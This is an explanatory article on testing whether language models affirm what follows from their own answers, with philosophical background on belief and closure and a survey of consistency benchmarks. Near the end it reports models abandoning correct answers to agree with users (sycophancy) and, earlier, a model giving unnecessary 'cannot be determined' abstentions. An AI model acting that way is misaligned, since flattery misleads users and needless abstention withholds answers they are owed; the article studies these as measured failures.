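# Testing whether a language model affirms the consequences of its own beliefs, and what a failure shows

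## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text in reply to text. Users ask language models factual questions, and many describe the answers as what the model believes. When people say that someone believes certain claims, they expect that person to accept what follows from those claims. Researchers test whether language models do this, and find that a model may say yes to some claims and no to a claim that follows from them.

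One example will serve throughout. A user asks a model whether it is true that Austria has no sea coast, then whether Vienna is in Austria, and the model answers yes to both. The user then asks whether Vienna lies away from the sea, and the model answers no. Here, "away from the sea" means only that Vienna is not on a sea coast. This follows strictly from the first two answers, because any sea coast at Vienna would be an Austrian sea coast.

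A model might answer "no" when asked whether Vienna lies away from the sea and still believe that it does, just as a person might deny a claim they believe because they misspoke, misheard or wanted to mislead. "Belief" here means whatever state or pattern makes it right to say that a system takes a claim to be true. Philosophers disagree about what that state or pattern is and whether language models have it, and this definition is neutral on both questions. A model affirms a claim when it says the claim is true in answer to a question about it. Affirmation is narrower than belief and easier to observe.

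### Entailment, closure and consistency

Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Entailment is a relation between claims, and it holds whether or not anyone has noticed it. A set of beliefs B is deductively closed when it contains every claim q that its members jointly entail, written B ⊨ q and read "B entails q". For example, "Vienna is in Austria" and "Austria has no coast" jointly entail that Vienna is not on the coast, though neither claim entails this alone. A closure failure occurs when a model affirms the premises but either denies the conclusion or declines to affirm it.

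Consistency is a weaker requirement than closure. A set of answers is consistent when all of them could be true together. Suppose the model had affirmed both premises but answered "I cannot tell" to the question about Vienna and the sea. Its answers would be consistent, because it affirmed nothing that conflicts with the premises. It would still fail closure, because it declined to affirm a consequence of them. The "no" in the original example is worse, because the three answers cannot all be true.

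In classical logic, an inconsistent set of claims entails every claim, so it can be closed only if it contains every claim. Any closed set that leaves something out is therefore consistent, but many consistent sets are not closed. Consistency is easy to achieve, since a model that replied "I cannot tell" to every question would never contradict itself.

Even a real contradiction can be hard to see. *Minimal Rationality* (Cherniak, 1981), a paper on how rational a creature must be to have beliefs at all, distinguishes explicit inconsistencies such as {p, not-p} from tacit ones such as {p, if p then q, not-q}. The inconsistency in the Vienna answers is tacit, because no answer is the negation of another and seeing the contradiction requires drawing an inference.

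### Logical omniscience

Some influential formal work on belief has closure built in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* treats Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) as the founding text of epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief. Hintikka interpreted both in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. On his account, an agent believes a claim when the claim is true in every world compatible with what the agent believes.

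Closure follows from this definition. If an agent believes both premises about Austria, then both are true in every world compatible with the agent's beliefs. Vienna lies away from the sea in all of those worlds, because it does in any world where both premises are true. So by the definition, the agent believes that Vienna lies away from the sea. The same reasoning shows that the agent believes every consequence of its beliefs, however many steps it takes to derive, and every logical truth, since a logical truth holds in all worlds. Philosophers call this result logical omniscience.

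No finite agent is like that. Cherniak points out that a single belief has infinitely many consequences, most of them too complex for anyone to state in a lifetime, let alone understand. More computing power would not remove this limit, even for a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy and all the time until the heat death of the universe. Hintikka, whom Cherniak quotes, restricted his axioms to worlds in which everybody follows up the consequences of what they know as far as they lead. Cherniak says the axioms then apply to the actual world "not at all". Hintikka also offered two replies to the problem of omniscience, but Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that both fail.

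The ordinary counterexamples are more instructive than the infinite ones, because they show different reasons for missing a consequence. Joe and Emma, two characters in Hoek's *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, each miss one without being irrational. Joe believes that a box holds exactly thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs, but has not bothered to work out that it holds 156 eggs. Emma thinks her car keys are nowhere in the house, but has not thought of the second drawer of the little cabinet by the front door. In a case Hoek takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, King William believed he could avoid war with France but had no belief about avoiding nuclear war with France, because he lacked the concept of nuclear war.

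None of these excuses fits the Vienna case well. The inference takes two short premises and familiar concepts, and the user's question has already raised the possibility. Since real believers are not logically omniscient, having beliefs cannot require believing everything that follows from them. That leaves open how much a believer may miss when the inference is as easy as this one.

### Weaker demands

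*Logic and Reasoning* (Harman 1984) argues against treating logic as a set of instructions for belief. Modus ponens, the principle that p and "if p then q" together imply q, has no exceptions, but Harman argues that no exceptionless rule for changing one's mind corresponds to it. When q is absurd, it may be sensible to give up p or the conditional instead of accepting q. Someone who accepted both premises about Austria and then found a tidal beach at the edge of Vienna should drop a premise. When q is harmless, there may still be no point in adding it to one's beliefs, since a person who filled their memory with trivial consequences would have no room for anything else.

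Harman doubts that even "avoid inconsistency" holds without exception. A person who finds a contradiction and sees no easy repair may do best to live with it and keep it isolated. Besides, a rational and fallible person ought to believe that at least one of their beliefs is false, and that belief guarantees that the whole set cannot be true together. Probability adds a further difficulty. Let a credence be a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.99 in each of fifty independent claims should have a credence of only about 0.6 in the claim that all fifty are true, although the fifty entail it. (Harman does not conclude that people should reason with probabilities throughout, which he thinks too costly for finite creatures.)

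The modest principle that survives is the Principle of Immediate Implication in Harman's *Change in View* (2012 reprint), which says that if one's beliefs immediately imply a claim, that can be a reason to believe it. A reason can be outweighed, so the principle permits some closure failures. But it does little to excuse the model in the example. The user has asked the question, so the worry about clutter no longer applies. The model has not withdrawn either premise, and it can easily repair the failure by changing "no" to "yes".

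Cherniak argues that an agent must make some inferences from its beliefs to count as having beliefs at all. If no inferences were required, attributing beliefs to someone would predict nothing about their conduct, and if perfect inference were required, no human being would have beliefs. Cherniak's minimal inference condition says that an agent with given beliefs and desires would make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful from the agent's point of view. For example, suppose a man below a dam believes that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains, and he does not want to drown. If he never concludes that the dam will break, his beliefs cannot lead him to flee. If he were like this about everything, Cherniak would deny that he had beliefs.

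How much an inference counts depends on how hard it is for the believer and on whether the believer has the premises in mind together. A trumpet player who is thinking both "if I play, the landlord will be angry" and "I am playing" has hardly any excuse for missing the conclusion. But memory can keep premises apart. *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (Cherniak, 1983) describes Jones, who has proved that a = b and that b = c at different stages of a long derivation. He assents to each when asked, yet cannot say whether a = c. We would still say that Jones believes both equations, and explain his failure by the fact that he was not thinking of them together when he wondered about the third. In a more dangerous case, Cherniak's Smith knows that a flame ignites petrol, but lights a match to see inside a petrol tank.

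Jones is the nearest human parallel to the Vienna case. Someone can miss one consequence, even an obvious one, and still believe the premises, so the model's "no" does not by itself show that it lacks them. On Cherniak's view, a general pattern of missing consequences would count against attributing belief in the premises as well as the conclusion. If a model never drew anything useful from "Vienna is in Austria", there would be little reason to say that it believed this. The parallel is limited, however, because Cherniak defines useful inferences by the agent's desires, and anyone who applies his condition to a language model has to say what takes the place of desires.

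Cherniak also distinguishes this condition for having beliefs from a stricter one for reasoning well. The stricter condition requires a person to make all the feasible inferences that, according to their beliefs, would serve their desires, and no others. A model could fail the stricter condition in the Vienna case and still meet the condition for having beliefs.

It has proved hard to draw an exact line between the consequences a believer must accept and those it may miss. If believers must accept every easy consequence, then they must also accept the easy consequences of those, and a chain of easy steps can reach a very remote theorem. Hoek replies that only steps that take no effort at all should count as direct, however many there are. His clearest candidate is the step from a conjunction to one of its parts. For example, someone who believes that tigers and zebras are striped believes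 that tigers are striped.

But on the possible-worlds account, even this small concession leads back to omniscience. Suppose that p entails q. Then p and "p and q" are true in exactly the same worlds, so on that account believing one is believing the other. Anyone who believes p therefore believes "p and q" and, by the permitted step from a conjunction to its parts, believes q. In the Austria example, an agent who believes the two premises as a single conjunction must therefore believe the conclusion. Hoek gives up the assumption that logically equivalent claims are always believed together, and treats beliefs as answers to particular questions. He also objects that rival accounts, which treat beliefs as sentences and limit the steps between them, leave that limit arbitrary or vague. The Vienna inference is easy by any reasonable ranking, but that does not settle whether a believer must already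 have made it.

### Stored beliefs and the readiness to say yes

At any given moment, a person is not thinking about most of what they believe, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) observes. A speaker in the Gifford Lectures gives the example of having believed for many years that Rome was founded in 753 BC, while seldom thinking about it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls a belief occurrent while it is at the front of the mind and standing, or dispositional, when it is not. A standing belief like the one about Rome is a stored belief, one that the person already holds before anybody asks.

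Joe's position with the eggs is different. Before anyone asks, he has no view on whether there are 156 of them, but if asked, he will multiply and then believe it. He is ready to form the belief but does not yet hold it. The philosopher Robert Audi named this contrast in the title of a 1994 paper, *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe*. Where to draw the line is open to dispute. Harman says that people implicitly believe that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002 because their explicit beliefs obviously imply it, while someone stricter could say that they are merely ready to believe it once the sum comes up. The person answers promptly and correctly either way, so a correct answer does not show which description is right. Similarly, a model that affirmed that Vienna lies away from the sea might have stored that claim from its training text, or might have worked it out from the premises when asked.

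Readiness to say yes is a third thing, because people say yes to be agreeable or when they are guessing, and they keep quiet about things they firmly believe. Cherniak describes an "assent theory" that would remove this distinction, according to which an agent believes all and only the statements it would affirm. The theory would settle the second question about Vienna, since the model's "no" would simply be its lack of the belief. Cherniak rejects it because it requires no inferences of the agent, allows every inconsistency and predicts almost nothing about what the agent will do apart from assenting and dissenting. His objection is a strong one for anyone who wants beliefs to explain conduct, but it leaves open what should replace assent as the evidence of belief in a language model.

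### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the tokens of a question into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic, whose settings were fixed in training. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. From the last of these it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It then picks one, usually by sampling (a random draw weighted by those probabilities), adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Suppose the first word of the answer about Vienna has a probability of 0.7 of being "Yes" and 0.3 of being "No". About three runs in ten will then begin with "No", although nothing in the model has changed between runs. Developers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, but the answer "Yes" would then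 not show how probable "No" was. Rewording the question, or putting other text before it, changes the activations and therefore the probabilities. Many current models can also write out reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. A model that first writes that Vienna is in Austria and that Austria has no coast has both premises in the text from which it computes its answer, much as Jones would if he wrote his two equations side by side. If the model writes no such reasoning and each question comes in a separate conversation, no step compares the answer about Vienna with the answers about Austria.

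## How the test is run and how models score

In a cross-query test, the evaluator asks about the premises and the conclusion in separate conversations, so that the model cannot copy one answer from another. The model does not compare answers across conversations, so the evaluator has to check whether they fit together. Tests of capable models have produced success rates above 95% and below 50%, and much of that difference comes from how the evaluators chose the claims, asked the questions and counted the answers.

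### Running the test

For each question set, the evaluator first chooses premises that the model will probably affirm and a conclusion that follows from them. Ideally, the training text does not repeat the conclusion thousands of times, because the model could then affirm it without using the premises.

Next, the evaluator certifies the entailment, often with a solver, which is a program that searches for a way to make a set of formulas true together. The evaluator writes the premises as formulas, adds the negation of the conclusion and runs the solver. If no assignment of truth values makes them all true, the premises entail the conclusion. The Vienna set needs a formula that most readers would assume without noticing: if a place on a sea coast is in a country, that country has a sea coast. Without it, the solver will find an assignment in which Vienna is on a sea coast but its country has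 none, and will report that the entailment fails. The solver checks only the formulas, so a person still has to check that the English questions mean the same thing. Disputed entailments can be missed at this step, and they are one of several reasons why an apparent failure may not be a real one.

The evaluator then asks each question in a fresh conversation and keeps the elicitation (the wording, format, context and sampling used to obtain an answer) the same throughout. In *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries*, Subramaniam measured the effect of varying it by putting 120 pairs of related questions to four models under six configurations. The configurations differed in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's text) or in whether the model had to reason step by step. The models contradicted themselves about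 twice as often when the two questions in a pair came under different configurations as when they came under the same one.

Sampling can produce failures too. Suppose a model has a 0.9 probability of saying "yes" to each of the three Vienna questions. If the evaluator samples one answer to each question, the model will affirm both premises and deny the conclusion in about 8% of runs (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1), although "yes" is its most probable answer to all three. Evaluators therefore often turn off the randomness, or ask each question several times and use the majority answer.

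### Counting the failures

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 question sets. In 800 of them the model affirms every premise, and in 150 of those 800 it denies the conclusion. The failure rate is 150/800, or 18.75%. The calculation excludes the other 200 sets because closure applies only when the model affirms every premise. Dividing by all 1,000 would give 15%, and would let a model lower its failure rate by denying true premises, such as that Vienna is in Austria.

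The evaluator should count abstentions separately. If the model contradicted itself in 150 of the 800 sets and answered "I cannot tell" in another 50, it failed closure in 200 sets, or 25%. Abstentions are common enough to matter. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes models answering "Unknown" even when the premises settle the question.

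A model can also abstain because of how it interpreted the permitted answers. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own test, which counts "Indeterminate" as the correct label when the premises conflict. The prompt lists three labels but has no instruction to use "Indeterminate" for conflicting premises, so a model could detect the conflict and still choose a different label.

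The failure rate should also be compared with how often the model denies the conclusion when it rejects at least one premise. In the invented example, the model rejected a premise in 200 sets. If it denied the conclusion in 38 of those (19%), then affirming the premises made almost no difference to its answer about the conclusion. If it denied the conclusion in 120 of them (60%), then its answers depend on one another a good deal, even though the failure rate is still 18.75%. The comparison is rough, because a model that rejects a true premise may know less about the topic, but it is better than using the failure rate alone.

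### Premises the model brings and premises it receives

In the Vienna test, the evaluator tells the model nothing about Austria. The test uses only premises that the model has affirmed, so the result bears on what the model believes. Many other tests state the premises in the prompt and ask what follows. A model can pass such a test without believing any of the premises. If it fails, it has made a mistake in reasoning from the prompt, which need not involve anything it believes.

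Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, supplied the premises by writing 390 case files, each containing facts and rules about a situation such as scheduling or access control. They asked roughly five related questions about each file. Each question presented a statement, and the model had to say whether the file entailed it, contradicted it or left it unknown. The group of answers about a file passed if all of them could be true together with the file.

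DeepSeek-R1, answering each question separately and without written reasoning, labelled 80% of questions correctly and passed on 56% of the groups. If its errors had been independent, it would have answered all five questions in a group correctly about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The pass rate can be higher because a group can pass despite some errors. For example, when the model wrongly answers "unknown", it makes no claim that could contradict its other answers.

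Salla and colleagues then added a solver that looked for clashes and prompted the model to revise its answers. This raised the pass rate to 94%, but that figure is for the model and solver together. The solver tests for the same property that the score measures, so a large gain is unsurprising. It is also unclear how thoroughly they checked the correct labels. They write in one place that a solver verified every label, but in another that they ran it on a sample of 50 cases and relied on agreement between three annotators for the other 340.

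### Early measurements

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, tested what a model affirms without supplied premises. They asked Macaw, a question-answering model from the Allen Institute for AI, yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants, using 12,525 sentences such as "a poodle is a dog". They compared the answers with 2,612 rules, most of them from ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense relations. Some rules are implications, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". Others are exclusions, such as "if X is a dog, X is not a bird". The score is

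consistency = 1 − (rules violated ÷ rules that apply),

where a rule applies only if the model affirms its condition. This is the same principle as dividing by 800 in the invented example. However, many of the rules are generalisations with exceptions, so breaking one is not always a closure failure in the strict sense.

Macaw scored 72.5%, but most of that score could have come from its tendency to answer "yes". It answered "yes" to about 98% of the true sentences, but only about 54% of the sentences it affirmed were true. It affirmed, for example, that a poodle is a bathroom. A model that always answered "yes" would satisfy every implication and break every exclusion. The dataset lists 1,836 implications and 776 exclusion rules, so if the rules applied to the test sentences in those proportions, such a model would score about 70%.

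Kassner and colleagues mainly wanted to repair the answers. Macaw answered that swallows have gills, but when the prompt included its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish, it answered that they do not. Including relevant earlier answers in the prompt raised consistency to 81%. Adding a solver that changed the answers that clashed most with the rest raised it to about 95%. The solver also raised accuracy from 69 to 86 on the F1 scale, which penalises both missed truths and affirmed falsehoods. But it sometimes replaced a true answer with a false one to make the set more consistent. Macaw had correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, and the solver reversed this because it clashed with the answers that rats catch mice and have tails.

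Yes-or-no answers do not show how close the model came to answering differently. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, measured credences instead. They trained 60 small models from scratch on texts in an artificial language that describes only the order of 200 objects. To find a model's credence that a comes before b, they hid the relation word in the sentence and read off the probability that the model gave to "comes before". They then took three sentences of which two entail the third, as "a comes before b" and "b comes before c" entail "a comes before c", and required that

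credence(a before c) ≥ credence(a before b) × credence(b before c).

If a model has a credence of 0.9 in each of two premises, its credence in the conclusion must be at least 0.81. Probability theory requires only 0.8, and Betz and Richardson present the stricter bound as an additional constraint. Some of the models violated it in more than 15% of cases, even though every text in their training data was consistent.

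Betz and Richardson favour an explanation from voting theory. The texts came from 15 simulated authors who agreed about some of the order and disagreed about the rest. For example, three authors might hold the orders a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Each order is consistent, but two of the three authors put a before b, two put b before c, and two put c before a. A model that learned the majority view of each sentence would therefore end up with a circular order. The violations became less frequent when the models trained further on texts they had generated themselves.

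Wang, Tramèr and colleagues apply the same idea to forecasting by scoring a model on the profit a trader could make from its inconsistencies. If the model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election, a trader can sell a one-dollar bet on each party for 60 cents each. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, whoever wins.

### Cross-query scores in 2026

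ECF-Bench, from *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* (2026), is the test that follows the procedure above most closely. Its 3,200 question sets cover propositional logic, reasoning about categories and chains of several steps, and the Z3 solver certifies the entailments. A model fails when it affirms the premises in separate queries but denies the conclusion. Across seven models, failure rates ranged from 17% to 58%, depending on the number of steps and the logical form. Models that answered single questions accurately still failed often.

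Asking the models to write out their reasoning reduced failures but did not eliminate them. ECF-Bench also tested checking for agreement across repeated queries, and repeating the premises when asking about the conclusion. With these measures, GPT-4's failure rate fell from 18.7% to 9.1%. However, when the premises are repeated, the model no longer has to supply them itself, so the lower figure partly measures how well it reasons from a given text.

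*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* (2026) introduces ConsistencyBench, which groups 1,904 questions into 493 sets. Typical failures are affirming "if p then q" while denying its contrapositive, "if not q then not p", and affirming each step in a chain of reasoning while rejecting the conclusion. GPT-4.1 did best of the eighteen models tested, which is odd because they included newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. It answered 83.0% of the individual questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7% of the sets.

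A gap of 36 points looks like strong evidence that the model's answers do not fit together. But a gap of that size can arise from ordinary mistakes. The sets contain 3.86 questions on average. If a set counts as consistent only when every answer in it is correct, and if each answer has an independent 83% chance of being correct, the expected score is

0.83^3.86 ≈ 0.49.

A model that got about one question in six wrong, with independent errors, would score about 49% even if it had no special difficulty in relating its answers. With 493 sets, the difference between 49% and 46.7% is within sampling error.

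This baseline depends on the meaning of "set-level consistency", which the abstract of *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* does not define. If the term means only that the answers could all be true together, independent errors would produce a score of at least 49%, since a set of correct answers is always consistent and some sets with errors are too. GPT-4.1 would then score at or slightly below the baseline. Under either definition, the 46.7% score gives little reason to think that the model has a consistency problem beyond its accuracy problem.

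The largest gap among the eighteen models, 57 points, is harder to explain in this way. If every question were equally difficult and errors were independent, the gap could not exceed about 46 points at any level of accuracy. A larger gap requires errors to be spread out so that most sets contain at least one. That would happen if the model regularly got one kind of question wrong, such as the contrapositive or the conclusion of a chain, and the rest right. A model that misses consequences would be expected to show this pattern, but the pattern could also come from a form of wording that the model handles badly.

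ConsistencyBench also includes a repair method. A program finds pairs of answers that contradict each other and changes them. Across seventeen models, it raised consistency by 6.6 points on average and accuracy by 2.8.

### Which reformulations cause the errors

An evaluator can find out which questions a model gets wrong by changing a question's logical form in a controlled way. Gu and Chen (2026) did this in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* with CRTBench, a benchmark of 350 question families, each with a base question and four reformulations. One base question states that if it is raining then the ground is wet, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. One reformulation replaces the conditional with its contrapositive, "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". Another asks whether it is *not* the case that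 the ground is *not* wet. Most families supply their premises, but some ask about common knowledge, such as whether cats are mammals.

A family counts as consistent only if the model answers all five versions correctly. This differs from consistency as defined earlier, because a model that denied in all five versions that cats are mammals would never contradict itself but would still score zero.

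GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got all five answers right in only 60.3% of families. The larger GPT-5.4 had the same accuracy on the base questions but scored 86.6% by family, and OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, scored 96.9%. GPT-5.4-mini scored 98.7% on questions changed to the passive voice, but 84.6% on double negation and 72.4% on contrapositives. Gu and Chen conclude that the logical changes cause the failures, since rephrasing alone hardly affects accuracy. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Immediate Inference*, also found that models handle negation and words such as "all" and "some" inconsistently, even in single-step inferences.

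The independent-error baseline is useful here too. Many families use the contrapositive, double negation, passive voice and a negated question that reverses the answer, on which GPT-5.4-mini scored 94.6%. Multiplying its four rates gives about 57%, close to the 60.3% that it scored over all families. Its low score therefore comes mainly from two difficult kinds of question, and there is no sign of a further tendency for its answers to come apart. (The rates are approximate. Gu and Chen define each as the share of families in which the model got both the base question and the reformulation right, but some of their figures are higher than the model's accuracy on the base questions, which that definition rules out.)

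When Gu and Chen set GPT-5.4-mini to high reasoning effort, its family score rose from 60.3% to 85.4%. Just telling it to think step by step raised the score by 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4's total stayed at 86.6% with high effort, but its score on nested negations rose from 50% to 94%, while its score on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%.

Nearly all of that fall came from abstentions. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 5 of the 250 questions in the "all" and "some" category. With high effort, it gave that answer to 119 of them, and all 119 were wrong according to the answer key. Gu and Chen interpret this as excessive caution. Without that category, GPT-5.4's family score with high effort is 97.7%. Reasoning removed most of the errors in one category but produced many unnecessary abstentions in another, so an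 evaluator who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that it had not helped.

### Why some tests look solved

*LogiConBench*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, reports by contrast that models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast already exceed 95% accuracy on earlier consistency datasets, including BeliefBank, so those datasets no longer distinguish between the best models. It introduces a harder test, built with a program that generates logically related statements and was used to produce 280,000 samples.

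In one main task, the model is given two to five statements, each marked true or false, and must classify the marks as consistent or contradictory. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-5 was right about 90% of the time with two statements and 87.5% with five. In the other main task, the model must list every consistent combination of true and false. The three Vienna statements have eight combinations, and only the one with both premises true and the conclusion false is impossible. The correct answer would list the other seven, and a model that left one out would get no credit. Five statements have 32 combinations. GPT-5 had the best exact score, 34%, and most of the other thirteen models scored below 1%.

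These results are compatible with the cross-query scores because the tests ask for different things.

| Test | Source of the premises | What the model sees | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank (Kassner and colleagues) | The model's own answers | One question | Respecting each rule that applies | 72.5% (Macaw) |
| ECF-Bench (*Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models*) | The model's own answers | One question | Not denying a conclusion after affirming its premises | 42% to 83% |
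| ConsistencyBench (*Logical Consistency Under Pressure*) | Related questions | One question | Consistency across the set | 46.7% at best |
| Case files (Salla and colleagues) | The prompt | The case file and one question | Answers that could all be true with the case file | 46% to 56% without reasoning or repair |
| CRTBench (Gu and Chen) | Mostly the prompt | One question | Five correct answers out of five | 60.3% to 96.9% |
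| *LogiConBench*, judging marks | The prompt | All the statements | One correct judgement | About 90% (GPT-5) |
| *LogiConBench*, listing combinations | The prompt | All the statements | A complete and correct list | 34% at best |

*LogiConBench* presents the statements together and instructs the model to look for a conflict, while a cross-query test presents one question at a time without mentioning the others. This is the most important difference between them, because a model could be excellent at finding contradictions within a prompt and still contradict itself across conversations.

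Results also depend on whether a paper scores individual questions or whole sets. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly, with independent errors, will answer every question correctly in only about 82% of sets of ConsistencyBench's average size. The same model could therefore appear to have nearly solved the problem in one paper and to fail almost one set in five in another.

The choice of models explains only part of the remaining difference. GPT-4 is several years older than GPT-5, but ConsistencyBench included models newer than GPT-5 and found none that reached 50%. Gu and Chen ran their models in April 2026, and the table has no scores for models released since the middle of that year, so how often the newest models fail a cross-query test is an open question.

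## Why a failed answer has several explanations

An evaluator who has seen a model affirm both premises about Austria expects it to affirm that Vienna lies away from the sea. That expectation rests on five assumptions:

- The model believes both premises.
- It takes the words in the same sense in all three conversations.
- The conclusion really follows from the premises.
- The model draws the inference.
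- Its answers report what it believes.

If all five are true, the model will affirm the conclusion. A denial shows that at least one is false, but not which. An evaluator who decides that the model failed to draw the inference needs separate evidence that the other four are true.

Small doubts about each assumption add up. If each of the five assumptions independently holds in 97% of question sets, all five hold in only about 86% of them (0.97⁵). A model could therefore fail up to about 14% of the sets even though each assumption is false in only 3% of them.

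*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) discards the sets in which the model rejects a premise, but this rules out only some of the explanations for a failed answer. The filter uses the model's answers to determine what it believes, so any fault in how the questions were asked affects the filter too, and there is plenty of evidence of such faults.

### Leaning towards yes or no

Some models tend to give one answer almost regardless of the question. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on short inferences about what is certain, probable or possible. For instance, if Savir must be at the party, he is probably there. They asked each question plainly ("is it true that…?") and in a negated form ("is it false that…?"), which reverses the correct answer. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, got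 55% right overall by nearly always answering "yes", but less than 10% right when the correct answer was "no". Claude Opus 4.7 leaned toward "no", getting 82% right when that was the correct answer and 57% right when the correct answer was "yes".

Hasan and colleagues score each model by the lower of those two figures, so a model can't score well just by favoring one answer. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that answers at random scores 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5, and the best of them, Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.675. The researchers switched off written reasoning wherever a model allowed it, so these results are for quick answers.

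A tendency to answer "no" produces closure failures directly. A tendency to answer "yes" can make a model affirm premises it does not believe, but it also hides failures by making the model affirm the conclusion.

The form of a question can also bias a model's answer. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts in several forms. In the neutral form, the model chose between two options, and in another it said yes or no to the first option. Over 3,394 English questions, GPT-4o chose the second option 1,265 times in the neutral form but said "no" to the first option 2,145 times in the yes-or-no form.

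The models seem to lean towards rejecting the claim put to them, whether that means answering "yes" or "no". Braun concludes instead that they lean towards the word "no" whatever it means, because "no" was also common when the question was "do you disagree that…?". But answering "no" to that question means accepting the first option, and GPT-4o did so only 1,476 times, compared with 2,129 times when asked neutrally. The other four models also accepted the first option less often.

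The difference affects how an evaluator should check the Vienna answer. Asking "do you disagree that Vienna lies away from the sea?" would not expose a lean towards rejection, because the model would reject the claim again. Asking whether Vienna is on a sea coast would expose the lean if the model rejected that claim too. The evaluator could also ask "is Vienna on a sea coast or away from the sea?", which gives the model no single claim to reject.

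### The order of the options

Models choosing between options can favour a position in the list. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a small model, Phi-3-mini, was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off. It answered A when option A was "heat", but it also answered A in three other orders, where A was "electrical", "solar" or "light". An evaluator who used only one order would have marked the model right or wrong depending on which order it was. In the three orders that the model got wrong, it still gave "heat" a probability between 0.32 and 0.44. "Heat" was a close second in two of these orders, and it lost in all three because of its position.

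The position of the correct answer affects larger models much less. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, four times, keeping the correct answer in the same position throughout each run. The accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B varied by as much as 57 points between positions. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 2 to 8 points in English, depending on the prompt, but by 21 in Chinese. Models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected.

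A high score can also hide position bias. According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Tamba ran every option order on four commercial models and could detect the bias only where accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%. Above that, the models made too few errors for it to show. The usual remedy is to ask the question in every order and keep only the answers that stay the same. *GYROval* (2026) describes this as the only workable remedy when a company's model returns text without probabilities. The Vienna question has only two possible orders.

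### Negation and implied meaning

Hasan and colleagues also compared two ways of negating the same question. "Is it incorrect that…?" and "is it not correct that…?" have the same literal meaning, so they have the same correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time with the first wording and 17.5% with the second, because its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 78% to 21%.

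These very large drops may have little to do with logic. In ordinary English, someone who asks "is it not correct that Vienna is inland?" expects to hear "yes", meaning that it is correct. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this reading. A model that answers this way has understood the speaker but is still marked wrong. Evaluators can avoid this by leaving such questions out, or by using "incorrect" or "false", which don't lead the listener to agree.

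Unambiguous negation also causes errors, but far fewer. Across all 29 models, accuracy was 71% on questions that began "is it true that…?" and 58% on those that began "is it false that…?". In *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem*, Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025) built pairs of entailment questions in English, Czech, German and Ukrainian, with the questions in each pair differing only in negation. They found that larger models may handle negation better, contrary to earlier work, and that the size of the problem depends on the language. "Lies away from the sea" contains a hidden negation, so an evaluator should check that a model handles such phrases when no inference is involved.

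Implied meaning can also affect what seems to follow. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), includes the sentence "John might clean his room or go to the lecture". Most listeners take this to mean that he might do either. On a standard logical treatment, the sentence is true even if only one of the two is possible, so a solver will not derive either possibility from it. A model that affirms both is therefore wrong according to the solver, even though its answer fits ordinary usage.

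### Paraphrase

A model can also answer one wording correctly and fail on another with the same meaning. *Beyond Compression* (2026) measured this with three paraphrases of each mathematical problem and sixteen attempts at each paraphrase. The fully trained Qwen3-8B failed all sixteen attempts at some wording of 3% of the problems it solved in another wording. The figure was 6% for Qwen3-4B and 56% for DSMath-7B. Because models differ so much, an evaluator has to measure sensitivity to wording in the model under test rather than assume a typical figure.

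A closure test therefore needs several wordings of each premise and conclusion. If the model denies that Vienna "lies away from the sea" but affirms that it "is not on any sea coast", the first phrase caused the failure. If it denies the conclusion in every wording, wording is a much less likely explanation.

### Agreement with the user

Models often change a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one, which researchers call sycophancy. Recent models still do this. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were often sycophantic under an ordinary prompt. Telling the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also increased what the paper calls paternalism.

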